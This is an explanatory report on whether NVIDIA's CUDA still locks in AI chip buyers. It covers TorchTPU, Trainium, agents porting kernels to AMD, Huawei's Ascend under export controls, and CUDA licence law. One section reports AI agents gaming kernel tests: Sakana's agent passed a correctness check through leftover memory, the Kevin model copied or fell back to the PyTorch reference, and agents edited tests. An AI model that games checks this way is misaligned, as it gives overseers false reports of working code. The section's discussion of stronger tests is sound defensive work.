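Some of NVIDIA's competitors now say that CUDA hardly matters. Marshall Choy of Rebellions, a South Korean chip start-up, told Business Insider that CUDA is no longer decisive for inference, 凤凰网科技 reports. NVIDIA's Ankit Patel replied that inference makes close tuning of hardware and software more important. Both companies sell chips and so have an interest in the answer, but each could be right about different customers.

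The claim is clearly true for people who use models through a cloud service. A customer of Amazon's Bedrock sends text and gets text back, and has no reason to care which chip produced it. According to The Information, an AWS executive has said that Trainium powers most of Bedrock. Trainium did much better on Bedrock than among the customers in the 2024 documents, probably in part because Amazon chose the chips and its own engineers did the porting.

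It is also mostly true for developers who fine-tune or serve well-known open models with standard libraries. They may have to pad their inputs and test the results, but they don't need to write kernels.

Many other PyTorch users depend on CUDA without writing it. Their programs may import packages that contain CUDA kernels, or call functions such as `torch.cuda.synchronize()`, which fail on a machine without an NVIDIA or AMD GPU. PyTorch now has a neutral interface for such calls, `torch.accelerator`, and programs that use it need fewer changes to run on other hardware. Wheatley (2026) reports in *Google unveils TorchTPU in a push to break Nvidia's stranglehold* that Amazon has also contributed code to PyTorch that separates several features from NVIDIA's GPUs. Someone still has to update old programs and packages.

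Researchers who invent new operations and companies that tune their own kernels for large clusters depend on CUDA the most. They are probably a small share of all AI developers, but they include some of the biggest buyers of chips. So most developers may well have stopped working directly with CUDA while a large part of the spending on chips still depends on it.

Meta is an exception. It now serves AI models in production on TPUs, using the new version of SGLang, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. This shows that a very large company can use TorchTPU in production. But Meta created PyTorch, helped build TorchTPU and can report problems directly to Google's engineers, so other companies should expect a slower start.

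### Open software for one company's chips

TorchTPU and TorchNeuron are open source, but only Google supplies TPUs and only Amazon supplies Trainium. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer NVIDIA's chips, so a company that depends on CUDA can switch cloud providers and keep its software. A company that moves to Trainium avoids CUDA but has to rent from Amazon.

Google has begun to sell TPUs to outside customers, including Meta. Amazon confirmed in June 2026 that it was discussing selling Trainium chips to other companies' data centres, but nobody had reported a signed deal by then, according to Digital Applied (2026). A customer that owns the chips still depends on a single supplier for the next generation.

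Cloud lock-in is easier to escape than CUDA lock-in if the program is pure PyTorch, since changing "tpu" back to "cuda" is as simple as the original change. Leaving gets harder each time the customer makes the program faster on one company's chips by writing Pallas or NKI kernels, padding inputs, or dividing the model to suit a grid of TPUs. The kernels run only on that company's chips. Leaving is also harder if the customer's data and other services are in the same cloud.

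Google's serving software can divide requests between GPUs and TPUs, so customers can keep using both. But on Google's managed service, both kinds of chip are in Google's cloud. To be able to leave, a customer needs a version of its program that it regularly tests on another provider's GPUs. That adds to the yearly upkeep in the break-even calculation, but it also gives the customer a credible alternative when Google or Amazon next sets its prices.

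## AI agents that port GPU code

Most ways of leaving CUDA still require someone to write kernels. AMD needs new ones for each generation of chips, Google and Amazon need them for each new kind of attention, and customers need them for anything unusual in their models. AI agents now do a good deal of this work. An agent is a language model that can edit files and run commands, so it can test its own code, read the errors and keep working without a person's help. In 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported that Claude had ported part of the company's software to AMD's MI355X in about three days.

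### How an agent writes a kernel

The agent first runs the model on the new chip with a profiler to see which kernels take the most time. It picks one, writes a new version and compiles it. If the compiler reports an error, the agent corrects the code. A test program then runs the new kernel and a trusted reference on the same inputs and compares the results. If they agree within an error limit, the agent measures the new kernel's speed, keeps it if it is faster than the previous version, and starts again.

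In this invented example, an agent ports a kernel that adds up rows of 64 numbers to an AMD chip with 64-thread wavefronts:

| Version | Change | Test | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Converted from CUDA | Fails: 64 ones add up to 32 | |
| 2 | Adds the missing exchange between threads | Passes | 80 µs |
| 3 | Loads four numbers at once | Passes | 52 µs |
| 4 | Uses a larger tile | Passes | 61 µs |
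| 5 | Version 3 without a wait between threads | Fails on 1 input in 200 | 47 µs |

The agent should keep version 3. Version 5 is faster because its threads no longer wait for one another, but this means a thread occasionally reads a number before another thread has written it. If the agent had used only ten test inputs, it would probably have kept version 5.

If this kernel takes 10% of the model's running time, cutting its time from 80 to 52 microseconds saves only 3.5% of the total. The agent therefore has to profile the model again and work on whichever kernel now takes the most time.

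AMD built GEAK, an early agent that writes Triton kernels. In *GEAK*, Wang, Joshi, Majumder and colleagues (2025) describe how one part writes the code, another runs it, a third analyzes the errors and a fourth looks for ways to make the code faster. On 30 kernels from AMD's software, GEAK wrote up to 63% correctly, well above the rate for language models simply asked for the code. AMD has since released Hyperloom. In *Tuning GPU Performance with AI Agents*, Bronsdon (2026) interviews AMD's Anush Elangovan about how agents use Hyperloom with ROCm 10 to profile programs, tune kernels and keep searching for faster ones.

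Shan and colleagues think that agents suit AMD particularly well because its compiler and most of its kernels are open source. An agent that gets a strange result from one of AMD's libraries can read the code to find out why, while with Nvidia's closed-source cuBLAS it can only experiment.

### Anthropic's port to the MI355X

Anthropic described its port of Claude to AMD's chips in a presentation to investors in November 2026, before its planned stock market listing. Tom Brown, a co-founder in charge of the company's computing, said an AI agent had Claude working on the chips after three days, "with basically no human intervention", according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Its AI Model Cut AMD Chip Switch to Three Days* (2026). The agent, Claude Mythos Preview, wrote or ported nearly all the kernels.

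A note on the slide limits Brown's claim to prompt processing (prefill) for one Anthropic model, as 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) reports. The three days did not cover training, the rest of inference or all of the tuning.

Prefill is a substantial part of the job because it needs fast matrix multiplication and attention, which are the hardest kernels for compilers. But decode needs different kernels, and a large service also has to run across many machines, which is where AMD's software was weakest.

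Anthropic has not published how fast the port ran. The slide mentions only a useful level of performance, which could mean 50% of the speed of an NVIDIA chip or 110%. Under the break-even formula from the first section, a chip would be a bargain at 110% but too slow to be worth buying at 50%, almost regardless of its price.

The slide compares the three days with 6 to 12 months for the conventional method. That would make the agent 60 to 120 times faster, but the two figures may describe different amounts of work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic Claude仅用3天完成AI模型适配AMD GPU，英伟达CUDA护城河遇挑战* (2026), the longer period is how long it usually takes to get inference working on a new platform, and inference includes decode. A fair comparison would need the time engineers take to bring prefill alone, on one model, to the same speed. The agent would surely still be faster, though perhaps by a smaller factor.

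### The weekend account from July

Brown had told a similar story on stage at AMD's July event. AMD had lent Anthropic a rack of MI355X machines to evaluate, and Anthropic expected a long project. In the transcript of AMD's *Advancing AI 2026* (2026), Brown says one engineer connected the machines to Claude, asked it to get them working and left it running over the weekend. A graph of the speed of Anthropic's "leading model" kept going up. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, recalled asking whether her staff were helping and being told that Anthropic didn't need help.

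These are very probably two accounts of one port. Both describe a single model on the same chip, and a weekend that runs from Friday to Monday is about three days. However, neither Brown nor Anthropic seems to have said explicitly that the port is the same, and the accounts differ in scope. In July, Brown spoke of the model's performance without mentioning a stage of inference, and Shan and colleagues understood him to mean Anthropic's inference software in general. The November note limits the result to prefill. The narrower version is safer to rely on, because a company has to be more careful when addressing investors than when speaking at a partner's event.

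In the July account, an engineer set up the machines, gave Claude access and chose the goal. Someone must also have decided how to measure speed and what counted as a correct answer, unless Claude could use Anthropic's existing tests, which it probably could. Anthropic runs its models on several kinds of chip, so it had working versions to compare with and code that engineers had already adapted to different hardware. An agent would have a much harder task at a company with poor tests and only one version of its code, full of CUDA calls.

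Anthropic also ported to a chip that will not run most of the work. It plans to install AMD's newer MI455X, which has 32-thread wavefronts and a different instruction set, so many of the kernels from that weekend will need new versions, although an agent can write those too.

### The money between Anthropic and AMD

Anthropic and AMD both gain if investors and customers believe that moving to AMD's chips is easy. On 22 July, the day before Brown's talk, AMD announced that Anthropic would install up to two gigawatts of AMD GPUs, starting with one gigawatt in the first half of 2027. AMD promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and will use Claude widely in its own engineering. The two companies will also use Claude to speed up the development of ROCm.

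AMD is Anthropic's supplier, customer and future shareholder. In November, Anthropic's listing documents listed AMD as the buyer of about $2.5 billion of shares, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists About $2.5 Billion AMD Stock Purchase* (2026). These Class N shares generally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so AMD gets a financial interest but little control. Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era* (2026) counts the investment among the AI industry's circular financing arrangements, in which suppliers invest in their own customers.

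Anthropic committed to a very large purchase after trying the chips, which is better evidence of its confidence in them than a presentation. The purchase also gives both companies a reason to talk about the three days and leave out how much work remained, though this is no reason to doubt the port itself.

### How well language models translate GPU code

Published studies are smaller than Anthropic's port, but they report their tests and error rates. In *CASS* (2025), Heakl, Hashmi and colleagues trained models on 70,000 matched pairs of NVIDIA and AMD programs. Their models translated 95% of the test programs correctly from CUDA source code to HIP, but only 37.5% from NVIDIA's machine code to AMD's. Translating source code is easier because CUDA and HIP are nearly the same language, and because source code contains names, types and loops that show what the programmer meant, most of which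 are lost in machine code.

Writing a kernel from scratch is harder than renaming calls. *CUDABench* (2026) asked language models to write CUDA kernels from text descriptions and found that the code compiled much more often than it gave the right results. A compiler checks syntax and types, so it won't catch a kernel that adds 64 ones and returns 32.

Generated code must also be fast. *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 250 PyTorch tasks, from single operations to whole networks, and counted how often a model's kernel was both correct and faster than PyTorch. At first, the best models managed this on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By the end of the year, Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025) reported correct kernels for all 250 tasks from an agent that can run its code and try again, and that also writes code for AMD's GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. The two results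 are not directly comparable, because correct is an easier standard than correct and faster, but such an agent clearly does far better than a model that has to get the code right the first time.

A new chip can benefit more from supporting every operation than from running a few of them fast. Another Meta project, *Agentic Operator Generation for ML ASICs* (2025), used agents to write Triton kernels for MTIA that cover 481 PyTorch operations. The kernels passed more than 20,000 of PyTorch's tests. Google's engineers filled about 450 cells of the dispatcher's table for TorchTPU, so this is roughly the amount of work a chip maker must do before ordinary PyTorch programs run. Meta's agents aimed for correct results first, and the important kernels still needed to be optimized for speed.

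Agents may also favour NVIDIA's platform, because models learn from public code and most public GPU code is CUDA. *MultiKernelBench* (2025) set 285 tasks for NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's AI chips, and found that language models did worse on platforms that were rare in their training data. Today's models are much stronger, and an agent can read a manual. But the agent's work is still easier when a chip maker publishes its documentation, source code and many examples than when it shares its manuals only with selected customers.

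### Why checking is the bottleneck

An agent can write hundreds of versions of a kernel overnight, far more than an engineer could read. People therefore rely on tests to check them, and the agent's search is very good at finding weaknesses in those tests.

Suppose an agent produces 1,000 versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest one that passes a test. Of these, 200 are correct, and five are wrong but pass because the test is too weak. Those five are only 2.4% of the passing kernels, but they are likely to be among the fastest, because a kernel that skips part of the calculation is usually faster than one that does all of it. The more versions the agent tries, the more likely it is to keep a faulty kernel that the test missed.

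A test's error limit can be such a gap. Softmax turns a row of 1,000 similar scores into 1,000 numbers close to 0.001. A test that accepts any error below 0.01 would pass a kernel that returns only zeros. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, removed KernelBench tasks with flaws like this when it used the benchmark in 2025. A better test would limit the error as a share of each number and also check that the row adds up to 1.

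A test can also leak the correct answer through memory. If it runs the reference implementation first and then releases its memory, the new kernel may receive that same memory for its output. A kernel that writes nothing then appears to return the right result in almost no time. Filling the output with meaningless numbers before each test prevents this. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced an agent that made some operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that one of the highlighted kernels was slower than PyTorch, and Sakana acknowledged that its agent had found a way around the correctness check through memory.

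Even the stopwatch can mislead. A timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish measures only the launch.

Some agents avoid writing the kernel. Baronio, Marsella, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained a model called *Kevin* to write CUDA, rewarding it for correct, fast code. During training it sometimes copied the PyTorch reference, or wrapped a broken kernel in code that called PyTorch whenever the kernel failed. The team had to withhold the reward for such answers. GEAK and related tools also needed safeguards to stop agents from editing the tests or calling ready-made libraries.

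A ban on libraries makes sense for measuring or training an agent's skill at writing kernels. In a real port, a call to rocBLAS may be the best solution, since AMD has already tuned and tested it. The customer still needs to know about such calls, because a hidden call to a slow general routine, or to the CPU, could pass every correctness test and make the service much slower. It is never acceptable for the agent to edit the tests, and the simplest protection is to store them on a machine it can't write to and keep some inputs secret.

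A translated program can be tested against the original. In differential testing, a tester runs the original on an NVIDIA chip and the translation on the new chip, gives both the same inputs and looks for differences. This method needs no separate specification, and a computer can generate as many inputs as there is time to run. The Kaizen project uses it for translated programs.

Random inputs can still miss rare errors. If a kernel is wrong on one input in 10,000, then 100 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching it. Raising that chance to 95% takes roughly 30,000 tests. Random tests of ordinary size never trigger some errors, such as those that occur only when a prompt is longer than the largest tile or when a row contains an infinity. Someone has to think of those cases or tell an agent to look for them.

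Rounding makes the comparison harder, since a correct port will rarely match NVIDIA's results bit for bit. The team has to set an error tolerance loose enough to accept good kernels but strict enough to reject bad ones. Small errors can also add up over the many layers of a language model, so the model may give slightly worse answers even when each kernel passes its own test. The team therefore also has to compare complete outputs and run the model's usual quality tests on the new chip. These tests take up GPUs, which AMD's own engineers were already short of.

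### NVIDIA uses agents too

NVIDIA also has agents that write GPU code. *Automating GPU Kernel Generation with DeepSeek-R1 and Inference Time Scaling* (2025) describes a system in which a language model wrote attention kernels while a checking program on an H100 tested each attempt and wrote the next prompt. With 15 minutes per problem, the system produced correct kernels for all of KernelBench's single operations and 96% of its short sequences of operations.

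The break-even formula measures a rival chip's speed relative to NVIDIA's, so any improvement in NVIDIA's speed lowers the rival's figure. If a rival chip starts at 70% of NVIDIA's speed and agents make its kernels 20% faster, it reaches 84%, provided NVIDIA's kernels don't improve. If agents also make NVIDIA's kernels 10% faster, the rival reaches only 76%. Rivals probably have more to gain from agents, because engineers have spent many years tuning NVIDIA's most important kernels and much less time on the rivals' kernels. Rivals also have more gaps in their software to fill.

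Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos slashed software work to onboard AMD GPUs*, argues that CUDA matters less if AI can write the low-level code that ties models to NVIDIA. IT之家 considers it too early to say CUDA's advantage is over, citing its developer base, its libraries and the close fit between NCCL and NVIDIA's networking hardware. Agents weaken the first two reasons because they can write missing library routines and don't need years of training on a new chip. They can also improve communication software, but they can't change the network hardware it runs on, and testing that software requires many machines at once.

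### Which costs agents reduce

In the first section's example, the buyer had a software bill of $3 million and broke even at about $17 million of hardware spending. The table shows how that changes if agents cut some of the costs. The amounts are again invented:

| | Port | Upkeep | Break-even hardware spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers only | $1 million | $2 million | $17 million |
| Agents do most of the port | $0.1 million | $2 million | $12 million |
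| Agents also halve the upkeep | $0.1 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Agents do most of both | $0.1 million | $0.2 million | $1.7 million |

Making only the port very cheap lowers the break-even point by less than a third, because upkeep is the larger cost. Anthropic's three-day figure is not evidence about upkeep. Each new model, driver and chip brings more changes to test, and an error that reaches customers can cost more than the port did. In the last row, even the start-up with a $2 million hardware budget would save money by switching, but this is realistic only if its tests are good enough that an engineer doesn't have to read each of the agent's changes.

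Agents can also raise the rival chip's speed, which has a larger effect. With the original software bill of $3 million, raising that speed from 75% to 85% of NVIDIA's lowers the break-even point from $45 million to $17 million. Agents don't affect the price of the chips, and NVIDIA can still respond with a discount.

The greatest benefit of these agents may be that buyers can find out how fast their own models run on another chip before they commit to it. Until now, a buyer had to pay for much of the port to learn this. An agent can write a rough port in days on a rented or borrowed machine. If the port's results are correct, its speed is a lower limit, since later tuning should only improve it. Anthropic used the MI355X in much this way, with one engineer and a rack on loan, before it agreed to buy two gigawatts of AMD's next chips. A buyer can also show a trial port to NVIDIA's sales staff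 and may get a better price without switching.

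## Chinese AI firms under export controls

The United States restricts which chips NVIDIA may sell to Chinese AI companies, so they often can't keep buying from NVIDIA, as other companies usually can, when a rival's chip is too slow. The break-even formula from the first section assumes that both chips are for sale. If only the rival's chip is available, a Chinese company that rejects it for being slow or difficult to port to will have less computing power. It may therefore accept switching costs that would not be worthwhile elsewhere.

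The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, which ruled out NVIDIA's A100 and H100. NVIDIA then sold the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips, until the US government barred those too in October 2023. NVIDIA next offered the H20, which had far less arithmetic power. The US government effectively blocked it in April 2025 and allowed it again that summer. In January 2026 the government began reviewing applications to sell the much faster H200 case by case, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. It approved sales to ten companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, with a 25% tariff. The Chinese government, which wants to depend less on American technology, then held up large imports. Several big internet companies obtained about 10,000 H200s each, while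 around 600,000 were in Hong Kong in early November. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has now stopped shipping them, according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026). Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced this on 17 November and gave no reason.

### MUSA and CANN

Moore Threads, a Chinese GPU maker, imitates CUDA much as AMD does. In its platform, MUSA, `cudaMalloc` becomes `musaMalloc`. The llama.cpp developers compile their existing CUDA kernels for Moore Threads' chips using a file that maps CUDA names to their MUSA equivalents. The company claims deep compatibility with CUDA "from hardware to the software stack" and much lower migration costs, according to Yicai's *Hard-Tech AI Leaders Post Earnings Beat* (2026). This is a sales claim, and AMD's experience suggests customers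 would have to check it program by program. Developers can keep most of their code and habits, but Moore Threads has to follow every change NVIDIA makes.

Huawei built a separate platform, CANN, for its Ascend chips, and it asks much more of anyone who writes kernels. *ENEC* (2026), a paper on compressing AI models, describes the hardware. An Ascend chip consists mainly of AI Cores, each with one unit for multiplying matrices and two for vector operations. The Ascend 910B2 has 24 of these cores. Programmers write kernels for them in Ascend C, which is based on C++. The central lines of a vector addition look like this, without the set-up and the queues that make each step wait for the one before:

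```
DataCopy(a_local, a[start], 128);
DataCopy(b_local, b[start], 128);
Add(sum_local, a_local, b_local, 128);
DataCopy(sum[start], sum_local, 128);
```

Eight vector units, each with a different `start`, would add 1,024 pairs. In the CUDA version, 1,024 threads added one pair each, and the hardware fetched the numbers. Here the programmer has to copy the numbers into a local buffer and copy the results back. A 192 KB buffer can hold the two inputs and the result only if each has at most 16,384 numbers of 32 bits. The code also has no threads or warps, so someone has to redesign a CUDA kernel to port it, because a tool like hipify can't convert it by renaming its calls.

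Developers who work only in PyTorch have an easier time, because Huawei supplies a counterpart for most of the layers below. Yu (2026), in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, describes the main ones:

| Job | NVIDIA | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Writing kernels | CUDA C++ | Ascend C |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Recording and replaying kernel launches | CUDA Graph | ACL Graph |
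| Running PyTorch | Built in | torch_npu, a plug-in |
| Serving models with vLLM | Built in | vLLM-Ascend, a plug-in |

HCCL differs from NCCL in its interface, its speed at different message sizes and its fault handling. A mistake in adapting to HCCL can ruin a training run without any error message, according to *DeepSeek 开源算子工具大礼包，联手华为昇腾，手撕 CUDA 绑定！*, an article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网.

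Huawei said in 2025 that it would publish most of CANN as open source by the end of the year. It promised only open interfaces for the compiler and its virtual instruction set, which corresponds to PTX. The PyTorch and vLLM plug-ins are also open source, so customers can fix them.

### Twelve patches for one machine

Yu, at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, had to make many such repairs. The study describes two services on a machine with 16 Ascend 910 chips. One used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to grade the answers of twenty other language models, and the other ran a version of the same model that also reads images. Yu had to make twelve changes to the source code of vLLM-Ascend to get them working.

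Most of the trouble came from combinations of features, as it did for AMD. The image model was too large for eight chips, and the software could divide each layer among eight at most, so Yu put the first layers on eight chips and the rest on the other eight. This model passes several parallel streams of numbers from layer to layer. At the boundary between the two groups, the plug-in merged the streams and then copied the result back into each, making them all identical. The program kept running but gave corrupted answers. The fault had not appeared with text models because their standard setup never split the layers this way.

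Another fault crashed the service on the first real prompt, after it had started normally. Under sustained load, some kernels accessed memory addresses outside the permitted range, which killed the process. CANN reported these failures only as numeric codes and register dumps, so Yu could not trace them. Yu wrote a program that checked the service every 30 seconds and restarted it when necessary, and also had to switch off several features that normally increase speed. Even with these changes, the grading service was fastest with about four simultaneous streams of requests. With six, its total output fell and each stream ran roughly five times slower.

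Both services eventually gave correct results. On two image question-answering benchmarks, the ported model matched or beat its scores on the original software. Yu concludes that engineering work costs more than the hardware. The study covers one machine and one version of the serving software, with no NVIDIA machine for comparison. Its models strain the least tested parts of the platform, so an ordinary model would probably cause less trouble.

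### Training on Ascend

Huawei researchers set out to show that Ascend chips are suitable for training. *MindVL* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes models for text and images trained entirely on Ascend chips, the largest with 671 billion parameters. It reports that a smaller model matched a similar Qwen model after training on a tenth as much data. This shows that long training runs on Ascend can finish and produce good models. The saving in data came from how the team chose and prepared the data, so it isn't evidence about the chips' speed.

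Outside teams have had to give up features that NVIDIA users routinely rely on. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) reports training a 7-billion-parameter Huawei model on eight Ascend 910B chips with little change in accuracy, but with `torch.compile` turned off because the chips did not support it. In July 2026, Yu's serving software still had no equivalent of Inductor, the part of PyTorch that generates fused kernels.

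The best figures on training speed come from *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), in which a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute gave the finished DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, further training on Ascend 910C chips. With the published open-source recipe, useful calculation reached 11.67% of the chips' theoretical peak. The team raised this to 34.22% by dividing the model better, moving some work to the CPUs and using faster kernels. A customer who followed the published recipe would therefore need almost three times as many chips as the team to finish in the same time.

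Before the improvements, the team found that communication took 52% of the chips' kernel time. About a quarter of the rest went to sparse attention, which relates each token to only some earlier ones. Matrix multiplication kept the matrix units more than 90% busy, but the vector units spent only about 9.5% of the sparse attention kernels' time on arithmetic. Most of the remaining time in those kernels went to finding and moving scattered data. DeepSeek's V4 models use this kind of attention in many layers, so a chip that multiplies matrices well can still train them slowly.

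### What DeepSeek runs on Huawei's chips

DeepSeek's first known attempt to train a large model on Ascend failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing people familiar with the matter, that DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run for its next model even with Huawei engineers in its office. It went back to NVIDIA's chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference.

DeepSeek itself has since confirmed some work on Ascend. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), its paper on the model, describes a way to let chips exchange data for some experts while they calculate with others. DeepSeek tested the method on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips, and it made ordinary inference 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast as good implementations without it. But the code DeepSeek published then was for CUDA.

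On 30 September 2026, DeepSeek released a version of the tile language TileLang for Huawei's Ascend chips, along with five libraries for jobs such as matrix multiplication, attention and communication. Each library corresponds to one DeepSeek had already published for NVIDIA's chips. In an announcement quoted in 龙's *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, DeepSeek claims that the libraries come close to the hardware's limits in several important tests, and that every TileLang kernel used in its training has a corresponding fast version on Ascend. "Corresponding" may well mean that DeepSeek wrote or tuned many kernels twice, although 雷峰网 presents this as one set of code for every chip. Huawei's engineers helped develop the tools, and the two companies are building a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips together, according to the Reuters report *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming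 tools* (2026).

DeepSeek probably trained V4 mainly on NVIDIA chips, since the same announcement says it proved TileLang on NVIDIA's platform and now uses the language for most of V4's training kernels there. 雷峰网 reported in September that DeepSeek's training still relied mostly on NVIDIA. Citing Bloomberg, it also described a $2.56 billion order for at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips, or about $16,000 each, mainly for inference. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that training on Chinese chips was a major priority and that Huawei might deliver chips for it from the fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

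DeepSeek has also adapted its models to chips that did not yet exist. According to the newsletter Geopolitechs, the company said that UE8M0, a number format it had adopted, was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips. The format stores scaling factors as powers of two, which need only very simple hardware. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips also support it, so adopting it did not tie DeepSeek to Chinese suppliers.

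### Liang on agents and TileLang

DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng has said that coding agents and TileLang have made AI software easier to develop, according to 凤凰网科技. The remark probably comes from a meeting with investors in May 2026. A purported transcript leaked in July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*). A team at Peking University started TileLang, and DeepSeek adopted and extended it, although 凤凰网科技 calls it DeepSeek's own language.

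The Shenzhen team's work partly supports Liang's view, since an agent called AuraKernel tuned some of the team's slowest Ascend kernels. But Lattner, quoted in the same article, thinks the excitement about agents is greatly exaggerated, partly because they have little public chip software to learn from. Xu Bing, who left NVIDIA in April to found the start-up INT21, argues that agents could even strengthen CUDA, because it has the best tools for checking what they write. Yu's experience fits Xu's argument, since an agent can correct a compiler error by itself but will struggle with a fault that CANN reports only as a number.

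### Did the controls create a rival to CUDA?

Critics of the controls argue that they pushed Chinese companies into building a competitor. Huawei had started CANN in 2018, before the chip controls, but Chinese developers had little reason to put up with its faults while they could buy NVIDIA's best chips. Now one of China's leading AI companies writes kernels for Ascend and releases them for free. Some of this work can help other Chinese chip makers, because TileLang also has versions for Moore Threads, MetaX and Hygon. The software will still exist if Washington lifts the controls. NVIDIA had chips to sell in China, and Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

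Other evidence suggests that Chinese companies stayed with CUDA wherever they could, because Huawei had too few chips and its software was immature. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the Ascend 950 has roughly half the performance of NVIDIA's H100 from 2022. It expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much total computing power as NVIDIA this year, mainly because Huawei can't get enough high-bandwidth memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so by Epoch's estimate the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong could match about 1.2 million Ascend 950s, more than seven times DeepSeek's order. The chip shortage also slows improvements to Huawei's software, because faults take longer to find when fewer people use a platform.

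Sales of the H200 show that Chinese companies preferred NVIDIA when they had a choice. They bought $2.4 billion of licensed NVIDIA chips in a single quarter, despite the tariff and Beijing's disapproval. By then, Beijing was largely responsible for keeping more H200s out, so American controls alone can't explain the recent switch away from NVIDIA, although they gave Beijing a strong reason to want a domestic supply.

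The two accounts fit different kinds of work, inference and training. Companies with strong engineers can now use Ascend for inference, and DeepSeek is spending billions of dollars on it. For training large models from scratch, the controls have led to kernels, plans and at least one failed attempt, while DeepSeek still depends on CUDA. Huawei expects customers to use its systems widely for training in 2027.

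## Licence terms, copyright and competition law

Programmers who download NVIDIA's CUDA tools accept a licence that limits how they may move programs to other makers' chips. Copyright law can affect companies that imitate CUDA's functions, even if they never accepted that licence. Competition authorities in several countries are investigating NVIDIA, although most of the known cases concern its deals and sales methods more than CUDA.

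### The clause against translating compiled programs

NVIDIA's *EULA* (2026), the licence agreement for CUDA 13.3, prohibits users from reverse engineering, decompiling or disassembling the CUDA toolkit's output for the purpose of "translating such output artifacts to target a non-NVIDIA platform". This output includes the PTX and machine code that nvcc generates from a programmer's source code. Disassembling a program means listing its machine instructions in readable form, and decompiling it means reconstructing something like its source code.

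The clause has been in NVIDIA's online terms since 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software* (2024), and it appears in the same words in NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2025). Few people noticed it until March 2024, when a software engineer called Longhorn found it in the files that come with CUDA 11.6 and later versions. Tom's Hardware suspected that NVIDIA was targeting ZLUDA and Chinese chip makers.

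Programmers own the applications they write with CUDA, but the clause limits what they may do with the compiled files. A programmer who compiles a kernel with nvcc and then translates the resulting PTX to run on an AMD chip probably breaks the clause. The clause doesn't prevent programmers from compiling the original source code with another company's compiler, because source code isn't output of NVIDIA's toolkit.

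ZLUDA's developers could argue that translating PTX is permitted too, because PTX is a readable language with a public manual, and a program that turns it into AMD machine code is compiling it, not decompiling it. NVIDIA could reply that "reverse engineer" is a broad term and that ZLUDA's purpose is almost exactly the one named in the clause. NVIDIA probably has the better argument, but the wording is ambiguous.

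It is also unclear whom the clause binds. A contract applies only to people who have accepted it, and someone who buys a finished CUDA program to use with ZLUDA may never have installed NVIDIA's toolkit. But developers who include NVIDIA's libraries in their products must distribute them on terms consistent with NVIDIA's, so the restriction could reach customers through the developer's licence.

### Recompiling source code

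Another clause in the CUDA toolkit licence allows people to use the toolkit to develop applications "only for use in systems with NVIDIA GPUs". A Tom's Hardware reporter overlooked this clause in calling it "perfectly legal" to recompile CUDA programs for other chips.

This clause does not affect a programmer who converts source code without NVIDIA's toolkit, for example with hipify-perl. AMD's other conversion tool, hipify-clang, needs an installed copy of CUDA, so NVIDIA could argue that anyone who uses it to port a program to AMD's chips exceeds the licence.

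The clause, read literally, could also cover much of the industry's portable software, since many programmers develop a program with NVIDIA's tools and then offer it for several kinds of chip. NVIDIA does not seem to enforce it that way. A court might read the clause as covering only the version for NVIDIA's chips, which would leave programmers free to make another version with other tools.

### Google v. Oracle

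A company that has never accepted NVIDIA's licence still has to consider copyright. To run a program that calls `cudaMalloc`, a rival platform needs a function with the same name, inputs and effect. The rival can write its own code inside the function, but it has to copy the interface, meaning the names, the inputs and the way the functions fit together.

When Google developed Android, its phone operating system, it wrote its own code for most of the Java functions but copied about 11,500 lines of declarations, which state each function's name and inputs, so that Java programmers could use what they already knew. Oracle, which had acquired Java, sued in 2010. The Federal Circuit, a US appeals court, ruled in 2014 that copyright protected the declarations and their organisation. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled six to two for Google. It assumed for the sake of argument that copyright applied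 and found that the copying was fair use.

US courts consider four factors when deciding whether copying is fair:

| Factor | Google and Java | A company that copies CUDA's interface |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the work | Declarations are less creative than most code, and much of their value comes from programmers' effort in learning them | Much the same |
| Purpose of the copying | Google built a new platform for smartphones | The new platform does the same work as CUDA, on other chips |
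| Amount copied | 0.4% of the Java code at issue | Probably small, if the company writes its own compiler and libraries |
| Effect on the market | Android did not replace Oracle's product | The new platform competes with NVIDIA's chips |

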